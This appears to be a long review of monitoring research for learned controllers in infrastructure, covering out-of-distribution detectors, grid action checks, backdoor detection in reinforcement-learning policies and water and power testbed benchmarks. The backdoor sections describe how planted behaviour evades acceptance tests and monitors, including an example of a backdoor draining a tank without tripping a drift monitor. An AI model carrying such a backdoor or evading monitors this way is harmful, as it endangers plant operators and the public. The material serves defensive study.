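Other monitors learn only from normal runs. In early 2024 the leading one was PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), which predicts each next state and scores the prediction error. Researchers had mostly tested such monitors on random sensor noise, which is independent from one step to the next, or on constant changes such as stronger gravity.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that many real disturbances are correlated in time. Dust on a camera lens, for example, causes a long series of similar errors. To imitate this, they trained controllers to cope with random noise, and then changed the pattern of the noise at a random moment during each test run:

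before: noiseₜ = εₜ

after: noiseₜ = φ × noiseₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here εₜ is a fresh random value and φ sets how much of the previous value carries over, for example 95%. In a second version, each value depended on the one two steps earlier. The overall size of the noise stayed the same, so a monitor could not succeed by detecting an increase in noise.

PEDM did little better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.59 when the noise affected the sensor readings and 0.57 when it affected the simulated system itself. PEDM judges each prediction error separately, and a change in the order of the errors may not make any of them larger.

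The researchers' own detector, DEXTER, looks at several readings together:

1. It takes the last ten readings from one sensor.
2. It calculates 794 statistics from them, such as the median, the number of peaks and how strongly each reading depends on earlier ones.
3. It scores these statistics with an isolation forest, a method that splits data at random points until each case is on its own. Unusual cases take fewer splits to separate, so they get higher scores.
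4. It repeats this for every sensor and averages the scores.

DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 28 of the 30 settings with noise on the sensors or the system. In one cart-and-pole setting with strong noise, it scored 0.93 and PEDM scored 0.60. The researchers also ran CUSUM on each detector's scores, setting DEXTER's alarm level so that about 1% of normal runs would trigger it. In the same cart-and-pole setting, DEXTER took 15 steps on average to raise an alarm and PEDM took 199, close to the full length of a run. DEXTER was much weaker on the robot arm when the noise affected the arm's movement, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.70.

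On the older, constant disturbances, PEDM performed best in nine of the ten severe cases. On the cart and pole, it raised the alarm within three steps, while DEXTER took 50 or more. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute the delay to DEXTER's need for a longer window of data, and suggest using the two detectors together.

### Two statistics instead of 794

In October 2025, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept most of DEXTER's design but replaced its 794 statistics with two. One is the mean of the last ten readings. The other measures how similar the latest reading is to the nine before it:

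similarity = s × exp(−d / σ²)

Here d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest reading and each of the other nine, and s and σ are constants. The isolation forests and the averaging work as before.

Suppose s is 1.5, as in the experiments, and σ is 0.3. If a tank's level has stayed at 4.0 metres for all ten readings, d is 0 and the similarity is 1.5. If the latest reading jumps to 4.1 metres, d is 0.09 and the similarity falls to 0.55, while the mean barely changes. A slow leak lowers the mean over several hours, while the similarity stays near 1.5.

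DEEDEE's reported gain of about 5 points in "accuracy" over DEXTER is a gain in AUROC. On correlated sensor noise, DEEDEE averaged 0.86 and DEXTER 0.81. When the noise affected the simulated system instead, the gain was about 9 points. Most of both gains came from the robot arm, and DEEDEE was only about 2 points better on the cart and pole. On the older disturbances, DEEDEE was about 3 points worse than DEXTER. PEDM again did best on most of the severe disturbances to the robot arm, scoring at least 0.95 on four of the five, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72.

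The 600-fold saving in computation is roughly the difference in training time, which was about 2 seconds for DEEDEE and 20 minutes for DEXTER. A plant that issues a command every five minutes can easily spare 20 minutes to train a monitor once. The saving would matter more at a site that has thousands of sensors or refits its monitor often. Unlike DEXTER, DEEDEE requires engineers to tune σ, for which Aljaafari and colleagues used another 100 simulated runs.

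### Which disturbances are hard to detect

PEDM also had the best average AUROC in the moon-lander tests of OOD-RL-Bench in July 2026, where Mittag and colleagues ran each of nine disturbances 20 times. The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each disturbance. The false alarm column shows the share of normal steps that the detector would flag if engineers set its threshold to catch 95% of abnormal steps. The delay is for the detector's actual threshold, and a delay of 334 steps means it never raised an alarm.

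| Disturbance | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Summaries of recent readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Summaries of recent readings | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Summaries of recent readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density of normal readings | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
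| Readings that arrive late | PEDM | 0.70 | 85% | 323 |
| Stuck engine | Density of normal readings | 0.92 | 51% | 45 |
| Every movement amplified | PEDM | 0.93 | 17% | 297 |
| Amplification that grows slowly | PEDM | 0.87 | 49% | 326 |
| Amplification only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.64 | 88% | 334 |

Four of the five disturbances to the readings were almost trivial to detect. Mittag and colleagues created these disturbances by editing recordings of normal runs, so the controller never reacted to the false readings. In service, a controller that received a false altitude might fire the wrong engine and change the rest of the trajectory. The other four disturbances in the table affected the lander in flight. They were harder to detect and are closer to the equipment faults that worry plant engineers.

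The stuck engine shows that a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. The AUROC was 0.92, but a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal steps would also flag half of the normal ones. The best detector for this fault responded to the lander drifting into unusual positions, which many other faults could also cause, so it did not identify the engine as the source.

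These results also depend on how severe the faults were. PEDM's AUROC of 0.93 for amplified movements comes from a fault that made every movement 2.2 times its normal size. The AUROC fell to 0.83 at 1.6 times and 0.61 at 1.15 times. An engineer would want to know about a valve that moved 15% too far, and PEDM could barely detect a fault of that size.

A short detection delay can be misleading too. When readings arrived late, the detector that used summaries of recent readings raised an alarm after 73 steps on average, much sooner than PEDM. But its AUROC was 0.53, so it could barely distinguish late readings from normal ones. Many of its alarms were probably false alarms that happened to come after the fault began.

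### A simulated power grid with an action check

A power line overheats if it carries too much current, and when one line fails, the others have to carry its load. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) trained controllers to manage these loads in a grid simulator. According to the appendix, the controller can either do nothing or disconnect one line.

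The action check simulates one step ahead. If it predicts that a command would overload a line, it replaces the command with a safer one, such as doing nothing. Malik compared four variants, with and without the check and with one or two levels of control. In the two-level versions, a learned policy proposes a broad change to the grid and a lower level carries it out. Runs lasted up to 200 steps. In the table, a peak load of 1 means a line reached its limit.

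| Variant | Small grid after a line failure: steps survived | Peak load | Large grid: steps survived | Peak load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 50 | 1.21 | 200 | 0.88 |
| Single policy with check | 158 | 1.14 | 200 | 0.91 |
| Two levels, no check | Not reported | Not reported | 200 | 0.98 |
| Two levels with check | 200 | 0.85 | 200 | 0.87 |

On the small grid, adding the check tripled the survival time, and adding the second level as well kept the grid running to the end. There is no small-grid result for two levels without the check, so the effect of the second level alone is unknown. On the large grid, which the controllers were not trained on, all four variants survived. The full system's peak load was only 0.01 lower than the single policy's, and the variant with two levels but no check came closest to an overload. These results do not support Malik's conclusion that the combination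 is essential.

Malik describes the check as enforcing safety whatever the policy does, yet the single policy with the check still reached an average peak load of 1.14. A check can block a bad command, but it can't restore a failed line, and doing nothing may also be unsafe. Malik acknowledges that a one-step forecast also misses overloads that build up over several steps.

The paper is also weak evidence because it describes the check-only variant in two different ways, once with a trained policy and once with random actions, and still contains a note about replacing the figures. Its most useful result for monitoring may be the number of blocked commands. After a line failure on the small grid, the check blocked about 24 commands per run from the single policy and 0.25 from the two-level one. A monitor could track this number, since a sudden rise would suggest that the controller was performing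 poorly. But it would need a separate baseline for each grid. On the large grid, the check blocked about 12 commands per run from the full system, although the single policy survived there without any check.

### Faults that lie between controllers

Several companies may run controllers on the same grid. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), from the US policy research organisation RAND, models a grid with two types of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce, and aggregators decide how much demand to take on for groups of customers. At each step, one randomly selected operator chooses a new level. It usually chooses one with a high payoff, but occasionally chooses a poor one.

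Operators with AI could pick any level, while the others could only pick levels close to their current one. Nothing in this model learned from data, so "AI" here means a wider range of choices. Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each number of AI operators. With three generators and three aggregators using AI, the grid quickly reached its best overall performance and stayed there. With six or more of each, a growing number of runs moved towards a much worse state, in which losses were about 300 times as large by the model's measure of total welfare.

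The grid slipped because the other operators could not make up for large mistakes. A poor choice from a narrow range does little damage, and the next operator can usually correct it. A poor choice from the full range may be too big to correct. The next operator may be a generator when the problem lies with demand, its own limits may prevent a large enough change, or it may make a poor choice too. (RAND's plain-language account adds that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves, but the model does not include any such confusion.)

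When Tapia and colleagues restricted the AI operators to nearby levels as well, the slide stopped, but losses were still about 65 times those in the best runs. They also modelled AI that made decisions faster, kept communications more reliable or picked the best option more consistently, and none of these changes caused a similar slide. The result may be specific to their version of the model. They adapted it from earlier work that had not reported a slide to a worse state, and they could not fully reproduce the original results.

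The experiments did not test monitors, but the model suggests why a monitor on each controller could miss a harmful change in its behaviour. Large changes are normal for an operator that can choose any level, so a monitor fitted to its past behaviour would not flag them. Whether a change does harm depends on what the other operators are doing, which the controller's own record does not include.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose twelve generators each vary independently around their usual output, with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, and all twelve then produce 10 megawatts more than usual. Each generator's reading is one standard deviation above average, and a reading at least that high normally occurs about 16% of the time. The total is 120 megawatts above average, but its standard deviation is only about 35 megawatts, so a total at least that high would occur by chance about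 once in 3,700 readings. A monitor of the total could easily detect the problem, but the companies or the grid operator would have to combine the data.

### Are the scenarios still too simple?

In 2022, Müller and colleagues criticised research on anomaly detection in reinforcement learning for training and testing on "overly simplistic" scenarios. They identified non-stationarity, meaning that normal conditions keep changing, as a main problem for future work.

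The newer disturbances are more realistic. Nasvytis and colleagues introduced errors that persist, and Mittag and colleagues added slow drift, late readings and faults that affect the controller's later decisions. OOD-RL-Bench also corrects for scores that rise late in normal runs.

The simulated systems have changed much less. OOD-RL-Bench reports results for one simulator and one controller, and the lander's state consists of eight numbers. A plant may have hundreds of sensors, which could be a problem for DEXTER and DEEDEE because they average scores across all sensors. A fault that raises one sensor's score by 0.4 would raise the average by 0.1 in the cart-and-pole simulator, which has four readings, but by only 0.0008 in a plant with 500 sensors. Aljaafari and colleagues recognise that averaging could hide such faults, and call for tests on larger systems.

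Non-stationarity remains mostly untested. In OOD-RL-Bench, each disturbance starts at step 166 and lasts until the end of the run, and everything before it is normal. The runs include no harmless changes, such as seasons, repairs or controller updates, that a monitor should not flag. A detector could therefore do very well in these tests and still flag every change of season in a plant. Nasvytis and colleagues in 2024 and Mittag and colleagues in 2026 answered the criticism about simple disturbances, but not the criticism about changing normal conditions. The 2025 work on DEEDEE reused existing disturbances, so it added nothing on either point.

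### What a simulator can and cannot test

The main advantage of a simulator is that researchers know exactly what went wrong and when. They can also rerun the same flight without the fault and compare the two, which nobody can do with a real plant.

Simulation's other advantage is that researchers can repeat runs many times, though many of these studies made little use of it. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 20 normal runs, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 14% (with 95% confidence). With no false alarms in 10,000 runs, the upper limit would be 0.03%. Mittag and colleagues used 20 runs for each disturbance, and Malik's averages cover between 5 and 30. SMARLA's tests, with about 900 safe runs in each simulator, measure the false alarm rate much more precisely.

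Few of these experiments tested whether an alarm would have helped. Zolfagharian and colleagues let each run continue after SMARLA's alarm so that they could check the prediction, and Mittag and colleagues scored the trajectories after the runs finished. Neither study tested a handover to a fallback controller. Malik measured whether intervening kept the system running, but the intervention came from an action check. The cart and pole experiment produced a warning of 104 steps but did not show whether another controller could have used that time to prevent the accident.

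A simulator also contains only the faults that somebody programmed, and results on real equipment may differ. Planted behaviour needs separate experiments. Normal runs in a simulator are tidier than a plant's records, which include sensor replacements, maintenance and operators overriding the controller, so a monitor would probably raise more false alarms in a plant than it did in any of these simulators.

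## Simulation experiments on planted behaviour

The faults in most of those simulations began at a set step and affected the rest of the run, whereas a backdoor stays dormant until the attacker's condition occurs. Researchers have tested monitors against backdoors mostly in video games and simulated robot contests. The nearest case to infrastructure is a simulated wireless network. The monitors usually caught backdoors that quickly ruined the controller's performance. There is much less evidence that they would catch a backdoor that does damage through ordinary-looking commands.

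### Why acceptance tests can miss a backdoor

Training a controller takes data, computing power and specialists, so many operators will buy one from a vendor. A malicious employee there could plant a backdoor in it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a programme on this problem in 2020. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single organisation can realistically vet all the data and pre-trained models it takes from others.

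Ordinary tests may not reveal a planted backdoor. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) trained two controllers to cross a small grid without stepping on lava squares, and planted a backdoor in one of them. In 1,000 runs without the condition that triggers the backdoor, both controllers succeeded about 95% of the time.

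A longer trial would not help much. If the condition occurs by chance once in ten million steps, a controller that acts every five minutes has about a 1% chance of meeting it in a year. An attacker could also pick a condition that never occurs by chance.

Buyers can have the network itself inspected, which was the main aim of the IARPA programme. Its teams either looked for statistical oddities in the network's weights or worked backwards to find the condition that activates a backdoor. The first method worked best on small networks. The second was more successful but slow. Reese and colleagues found that a technique that worked for one type of AI, such as image recognition, often failed for another. Nobody found a way to remove a backdoor and be certain that it was gone. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of defence, including continuous monitoring for abnormal behaviour.

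### BehaviorGuard: drift in the controller's choices

BehaviorGuard looks for changes in the probabilities that a controller gives to its possible commands. At each step it calculates a drift score:

drift = ½ × Σ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability of command k at this step, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability over clean runs. The sum is over all commands.

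Suppose a controller can close, hold or open a valve. In clean runs, the average probabilities of these actions are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.1. A step with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 has a drift of 0.7. If the controller suddenly favours closing, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the drift is 10.5.

To judge a whole run, Yu and colleagues calculate the mean drift and the "tail", the share of steps whose drift scores would be rare in clean runs. They express each as a number of standard deviations from its average in clean runs, add the two and divide by √2. If the result is above the 95th percentile for clean runs, they treat the controller as possibly backdoored.

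During operation, BehaviorGuard flags each step whose drift is above the 95th percentile for clean steps. After five flags in a row, it replaces about half of the controller's commands, chosen at random, with the most common command at the same point in clean runs.

The table gives average scores over 1,000 games for each of four Atari video games.

| Game | Clean play | Backdoor active | Backdoor active, with BehaviorGuard |
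|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |

The AUROC was above 0.90 in all four games, and the guard did not lower scores in clean play.

In three of the games, the guarded controller did better with its backdoor active than the unguarded one did in clean play. This is odd because half of the guarded controller's commands still came from the backdoored policy, and the replacements ignored what was happening in the game. Yu and colleagues attribute such gains to "regularization effects", but a fixed list of commands could also work well if each game unfolds in much the same way. A plant is less predictable. If a water main bursts at two in the morning, the usual command for that hour may be wrong, so a fallback controller that reads the sensors would be safer.

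BehaviorGuard was less consistent against backdoors that made the controller act erratically than against those that pushed it towards one harmful command. Yu and colleagues conclude that it is more reliable against sustained drift than against isolated deviations. This is because BehaviorGuard waits for five flags before it intervenes, so it would never intervene if a grid controller disconnected one important line and then behaved normally.

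It also needed an extra measure in two-player contests, where a controller's normal behaviour varies with its opponent's. The mean and tail alone gave AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84 and caught only about half of the backdoored runs at a false alarm rate of 1%. Yu and colleagues then added a measure of how quickly the pattern of drift changes, which raised the AUROCs to at least 0.96 and the detection rate to about 90%. A grid with several independent operators is more like these contests than like a single-player game.

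### PolicyGuard: distance from normal runs

Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, describe a monitor that does without action probabilities and needs only the states the controller observed and the commands it sent. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The uncertainty is low close to the data used to fit the model and rises further away. In the simplest case, with one stored example and no noise,

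uncertainty = 1 − exp(−d² / γ²)

where d is the distance from the stored example and γ sets how quickly the similarity fades. The uncertainty is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1γ, 0.63 at γ and 0.98 at 2γ.

PolicyGuard works as follows:

1. Engineers record normal runs in an environment that they trust not to contain the attacker's condition. Guo and Huang used 20,000 runs of up to 200 steps.
2. They train a neural network that condenses the run up to each step into a short list of numbers, together with a Gaussian process that predicts the run's final reward from these lists.
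3. During operation the monitor has only the run so far, but the model needs a complete one. The monitor therefore borrows endings from recorded runs, and calculates the uncertainty of the current step with each ending. About 64 endings were enough.
4. It drops the highest and lowest quarters of these values and averages the rest. A high average suggests that a backdoor is active.

The average AUROC was 0.856 in three Atari games, where the attacker altered the controller's observations, and 0.859 in four two-player contests, where an opponent's moves activated the backdoor. The lowest result was 0.766, in a race between simulated ants. Another method averaged 0.900 on the Atari games, but it needed the action probabilities.

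An AUROC of about 0.86 still allows many false alarms. Against a newer type of backdoor in two Atari games, PolicyGuard caught 75% of the harmful steps in one game and 80% in the other, and flagged about 10% of the normal steps. For a controller that acts every five minutes, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 29 false flags a day.

Guo and Huang tested only the first four steps after a backdoor became active. Controllers in these games usually needed at least seven harmful steps in a row to fail, so an alarm within four steps would leave time to intervene. There may be less time in a power grid, because one wrong switching command can overload a line.

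The researchers also tried to defeat their own monitor. In two of the contests, they adjusted the harmful commands so that the uncertainty for these commands matched that for normal ones. The controller then did not learn the backdoor unless they tampered with a much larger share of the training. With that much tampering, it played badly even in normal conditions, and the uncertainty rose well above normal. In Breakout, they searched for a condition that would keep the uncertainty low, but the monitor still had an AUROC of 0.837.

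These results are encouraging, but in both tests Guo and Huang refitted the monitor after designing the attack, so the attack was aimed at an older version of the monitor. An outside team with more freedom to adapt might attack it more successfully. Guo and Huang also prove that planted behaviour has a higher average uncertainty than normal behaviour, but the proof assumes that planted behaviour lies further from the stored examples by a fixed margin. A buyer cannot check that assumption for an unknown backdoor.

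### Searching for harmful behaviour before installation

A buyer with a good simulator can look for a backdoor before the controller goes into service. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a game against the controller. A search program controls whatever might carry the condition that triggers the backdoor, such as an opponent's moves or the signals from one phone, and tries to make the controller perform badly. It tests many sequences, concentrating on variations of the most damaging ones, then replays the best candidates to confirm that they reliably cause harm.

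Chen and colleagues tested this on two robot contests and a simulated wireless network. In the network, the controller decides which base station serves each phone and at what power. The table shows how often a search of up to 1,000 simulated runs found at least one confirmed way to activate the backdoor.

| Simulator | Random search | Earlier method | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 3% | 61% | 99.7% |
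| Ant robots | 59% | 60% | 94.6% |
| Wireless network, backdoor easy to activate | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Wireless network, moderately hard | 2.0% | 48% | 90.6% |
| Wireless network, hardest | 1.5% | 12% | 73.5% |

The guided search found nothing in controllers without backdoors. In the wireless network, 1,000 runs of random inputs found the backdoor no more than 2% of the time, so an acceptance test that relied on random inputs could easily miss one.

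Detection was harder when the phones were close to a base station, because strong signals masked the backdoor's effect. A water system with a large reserve could mask a harmful command in the same way, since nothing would go wrong until much later.

A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the controller is safe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss rare conditions, and suggest repeating it from different random starting points. In the wireless network, each search looked only ten steps ahead, which would be 50 minutes for a controller that acts every five minutes. A search also can't find a condition that the simulator leaves out, such as a season or a sensor reading.

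### Reading the network's activations

Some monitors look for an active backdoor inside the network instead of in its commands. In their grid world, Vyas and colleagues recorded the normal range of each neuron's activation over 10,000 clean runs, then flagged a run if too many neurons went outside their ranges. The best version caught 92% of the runs with an active backdoor and flagged 3% of the clean ones. But they chose it from 720 combinations of settings by comparing results on runs with an active backdoor, which a buyer would not have.

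They also showed why checking the controller's inputs may not be enough. An earlier defence, which removed unfamiliar features from the game screen before it reached the controller, worked when the attacker's condition was conspicuous but failed when it looked like an ordinary part of the game. Vyas (2025), in *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed the activation method into a real-time monitor called Neural Watchdog, but again tested it only in grid worlds and Atari games.

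*TMT* (2026) applies the idea to robots that use a camera to follow written instructions. The monitor scores how far the network's internal representation of its input is from normal, and how unusually that representation changes from one layer to the next. Its developers fitted the monitor on three tasks and tested it on others. Across three kinds of backdoor, it detected 100%, 83% and 74% of the backdoored runs and wrongly flagged 0.6%, 8.6% and 0% of the clean runs. In a small trial on a real robot arm, it detected every active backdoor with no false alarms.

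These figures depend on an earlier detection, because the monitor selects which pair of layers to watch only after it has detected the backdoor activating on a familiar task. In a plant, the backdoor might do damage the first time it activates, before the monitor has selected the layers.

Reading activations could reveal a backdoor even when each command looks reasonable, which is an advantage over BehaviorGuard if the vendor allows access to the network.

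### Does planted behaviour always leave a trace in the commands?

Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor must bias a controller's action probabilities even while dormant. Drift scores were more spread out for backdoored controllers than for clean ones in Breakout, but less spread out in a two-player contest.

An engineer needs runs from a clean version of the controller to see that difference. A buyer who has only the finished policy can't record such runs, and a baseline recorded from that policy would include any dormant bias.

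A dormant backdoor may not cause any bias. In some of Guo and Huang's tests, the harmful behaviour was separate from the normal policy, so the controller acted exactly like a clean one until the condition occurred. No monitor of its behaviour could have detected the backdoor before then. PolicyGuard detected it once it was active, with average AUROCs of 0.868 and 0.878, while several other defences did no better than guessing.

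An active backdoor has to change at least one command to do harm, but the new command may be one that the controller often sends. BehaviorGuard's drift score compares each step with averages over whole runs, so it does not account for whether a command suits the current situation.

For example, suppose the tank's controller can close the valve by 2 percentage points, hold it or open it by 2 points. The controller is almost certain of its choice at each step, and on normal nights it closes on 10% of steps, holds on 80% and opens on 10%. The drift is then about 0.2 for holding and 6.6 for either closing or opening. Because closing and opening make up 20% of normal steps, the 95th percentile of drift is also 6.6. No command's drift can exceed that, so BehaviorGuard would never flag a step.

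On a normal night of 72 steps, the controller opens and closes the valve about seven times each. Suppose a backdoor makes the controller close the valve 14 times in a row from midnight and then hold. The mean drift and the tail are the same as on a normal night, because neither depends on the order of the commands or on whether the valve opens or closes. But by six o'clock the tank has lost 306 cubic metres, about three quarters of the reserve.

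The CUSUM monitor on the water level would raise an alarm at 1:45, after a loss of 68 cubic metres, because it measures what happened to the water. PolicyGuard might also catch this backdoor, since it considers the order of earlier steps, but Guo and Huang tested it on backdoors that made the controller fail quickly.

Planted behaviour may therefore leave no trace in the commands. A backdoor that drains a tank must change the water level, even if every command looks normal, so a plant monitor should score the plant's response as well as the controller's commands. The change may still be too small to detect, or false readings may hide it.

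Yu and colleagues have not tested BehaviorGuard against attackers who deliberately minimise drift, and leave this to future work. They also say it may need recalibration when conditions change or the policy is updated. An attacker could use a policy update to introduce a backdoor, which recalibration could then build into the baseline.

### What games can show about a pump station or a grid

The game experiments show that a controller with a backdoor can pass long tests, and that a monitor can detect some backdoors without being given the condition that activates them. The experiments also help rule methods out, since a monitor that misses a backdoor in Breakout needs strong evidence from elsewhere before anyone relies on it in a waterworks.

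The detection rates are unlikely to carry over to infrastructure. The active backdoor in Breakout cut the controller's score by 93%, and many of the other backdoors made a robot fall or lose at once. An attacker who wanted to wear out pumps or use up a reserve could do so with much smaller changes. PolicyGuard also needs a reward to fit its model, and many plants have no equivalent of a game's score.

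Clean data are easier to collect in a game than in a plant. PolicyGuard's 20,000 runs contain up to 4 million steps, and a controller that acts every five minutes would need 38 years to produce that many. Engineers could generate the data in a simulator of the plant, but Guo and Huang list the gap between simulation and reality as a limitation of their work. Their monitor also became much less accurate when they added strong random noise to the controller's observations.

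Games may also make attacks look easier than they would be in a plant. According to *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), most experiments use Atari-style games or simplified control tasks in which the attacker can alter everything the controller observes. An attacker at a pump station might be able to influence only one or two sensors. Water levels also change more slowly than conditions in a game, so operators have more time to respond.

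The simulated wireless network is closer to infrastructure than the games are, but Chen and colleagues used it to test a search for the backdoor and a way of correcting the controller's actions once the backdoor was found. They did not test a monitor for recognising unknown backdoors in service. The games also lacked a plant's other protections, such as action checks and interlocks. These would already block many crude attacks of the kind the monitors caught, so the backdoors left for a plant's monitor to detect would mostly be those whose commands stay within permitted limits.

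## Experiments on physical testbeds and recorded plant data

Testbeds have working pumps, pipes and boilers on a small scale, so they reproduce some of the irregular behaviour that simulators leave out. Much of the published work on industrial monitors uses recordings from two water systems in Singapore and a model power plant in South Korea. Each dataset covers normal operation and periods when researchers attacked the plant. Conventional programmed controllers ran all three plants, which limits what the recordings can show about learned controllers.

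### The three testbeds

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small treatment plant at iTrust, a cybersecurity research centre in Singapore. It filters about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, and each stage has its own programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that follows rules written by an engineer. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, describe the best-known recording. They started with empty tanks, ran the plant normally for seven days and attacked it during the next four. They staged 36 attacks by intercepting network messages and changing the sensor readings on their way to the controllers. In 26 of the attacks they targeted a single point. (iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page counts 41 attacks.)

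WADI (Water Distribution) can take treated water from SWaT. According to *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), the water passes from storage tanks to elevated reservoirs, then to consumer tanks that follow a preset demand pattern. The plant was unstable for part of the recording, according to iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page. In 2019 iTrust removed those readings and added labels.

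HAI joins a boiler, a turbine and a pumped-water system through a simulator of power generation, so a change in one affects the others. *Two ICS Security Datasets and Anomaly Detection Contest* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 version, in which a scheduler changed the set points through the day, as an operator would. An automated tool carried out the attacks, and in some of them it changed a set point and hid the change from the operator's screen.

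| | SWaT | WADI | HAI (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | 51 | 123 | 78 |
| Normal operation | 7 days | 14 days | 11 days |
| Period with attacks | 4 days | 2 days | 5 days |
| Attacks staged | 36 or 41 | 15 | 50 |
| Share of test time under attack | 12% | 6% | 2–4% |

The shares for SWaT and WADI come from *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), but they depend on the version of the dataset. *Position* (2024), a critique of anomaly detection research, lists one version of WADI with 9.45% of its test data under attack and another with 5.31%, so two papers that report results on WADI may have used different data.

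Goh and colleagues logged when each attack began and ended, then labelled every second in between as an attack. The labels mark when the attackers were active, which can differ from when the plant was abnormal. In one attack, they switched off a pump and held a tank's reported level at 700 millimetres for 12 minutes so that the tank would overflow. The readings took nearly two hours to settle. A monitor that correctly flagged the disturbance after the 12 minutes would be scored as raising false alarms.

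### Fitting and scoring a monitor

Researchers usually fit a monitor and set its threshold on the normal days. They then run it over the days with attacks and compare its flags with the labels, second by second. Precision is the share of flagged seconds that belong to an attack. Recall is the share of attacked seconds that the monitor flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

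F1 is 1 for a perfect monitor and falls towards 0 if either precision or recall is low. It doesn't count the normal seconds that a monitor correctly leaves unflagged, so it depends heavily on how much of the test consists of attacks. A monitor that flagged every second would have an F1 of 0.216 on SWaT and 0.109 on WADI.

Kreso and colleagues' monitor gets its predictions from a digital twin, a model that runs alongside the plant. They set the monitor's threshold so that about 1% of attack-free validation data would exceed it. They compared the monitor with four other methods.

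| Method | SWaT precision | SWaT recall | SWaT F1 | WADI precision | WADI recall | WADI F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | 0.910 | 0.766 | 0.832 | 0.785 | 0.505 | 0.615 |
| TranAD (neural network) | 0.885 | 0.772 | 0.825 | 0.751 | 0.501 | 0.602 |
| GDN (neural network) | 0.892 | 0.742 | 0.810 | 0.710 | 0.475 | 0.570 |
| USAD (neural network) | 0.871 | 0.731 | 0.795 | 0.682 | 0.450 | 0.542 |
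| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.852 | 0.528 | 0.651 | 0.551 | 0.306 | 0.395 |

Every method scored between 0.22 and 0.26 lower on WADI than on SWaT, so most of the gap comes from the dataset. Kreso and colleagues blame the three attacks hidden in normal noise, and prediction errors that did not quite follow the bell-shaped distribution their method assumes. The second problem would lower precision, but missed attacks appear to matter much more. The false alarm rate works out at about 1% on both plants, and if the monitor had caught 77% of the attacked time on WADI, as it did on SWaT, its F1 would have been about 0.80. The three faint attacks are unlikely to account for all of the missed time unless they lasted much longer than the others.

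The same monitor would have a far lower F1 in service, where attacks are rare. If there were one ten-minute attack a year and the monitor had the same recall and false alarm rate as on SWaT, its F1 would be about 0.003.

### Crediting a whole attack for one flag

In many papers, researchers apply a rule called point adjustment before they calculate F1. If a monitor flags any second of an attack, they count every second of that attack as flagged. The rationale, according to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), is that one alert during an attack may be enough for operators to respond in time.

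An invented ten-step record shows the effect. The attack lasts from step 4 to step 9, and the monitor flags steps 2 and 8.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | | | | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
| Monitor's flags | | yes | | | | | | yes | | |
| Flags after adjustment | | yes | | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | |

Before adjustment, one of the monitor's two flags is correct, and the monitor has caught one of the six attacked steps. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.17 and F1 is 0.25. After adjustment, six of seven flags are correct and recall is 1, so F1 rises to 0.92. Flagging all ten steps would have given an F1 of 0.75. The adjusted score also doesn't show that the monitor first flagged the attack at its fifth step.

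Long attacks make the problem worse, because a few scattered flags hit most of them at least once while raising few false alarms. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) found that random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) got a similar result on WADI from a random detector that flagged only 0.17% of the record.

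One SWaT attack lasted about ten hours, roughly two thirds of the total attack time. A monitor that flagged one second of that attack, and nothing else in four days, would have an adjusted F1 of about 0.8.

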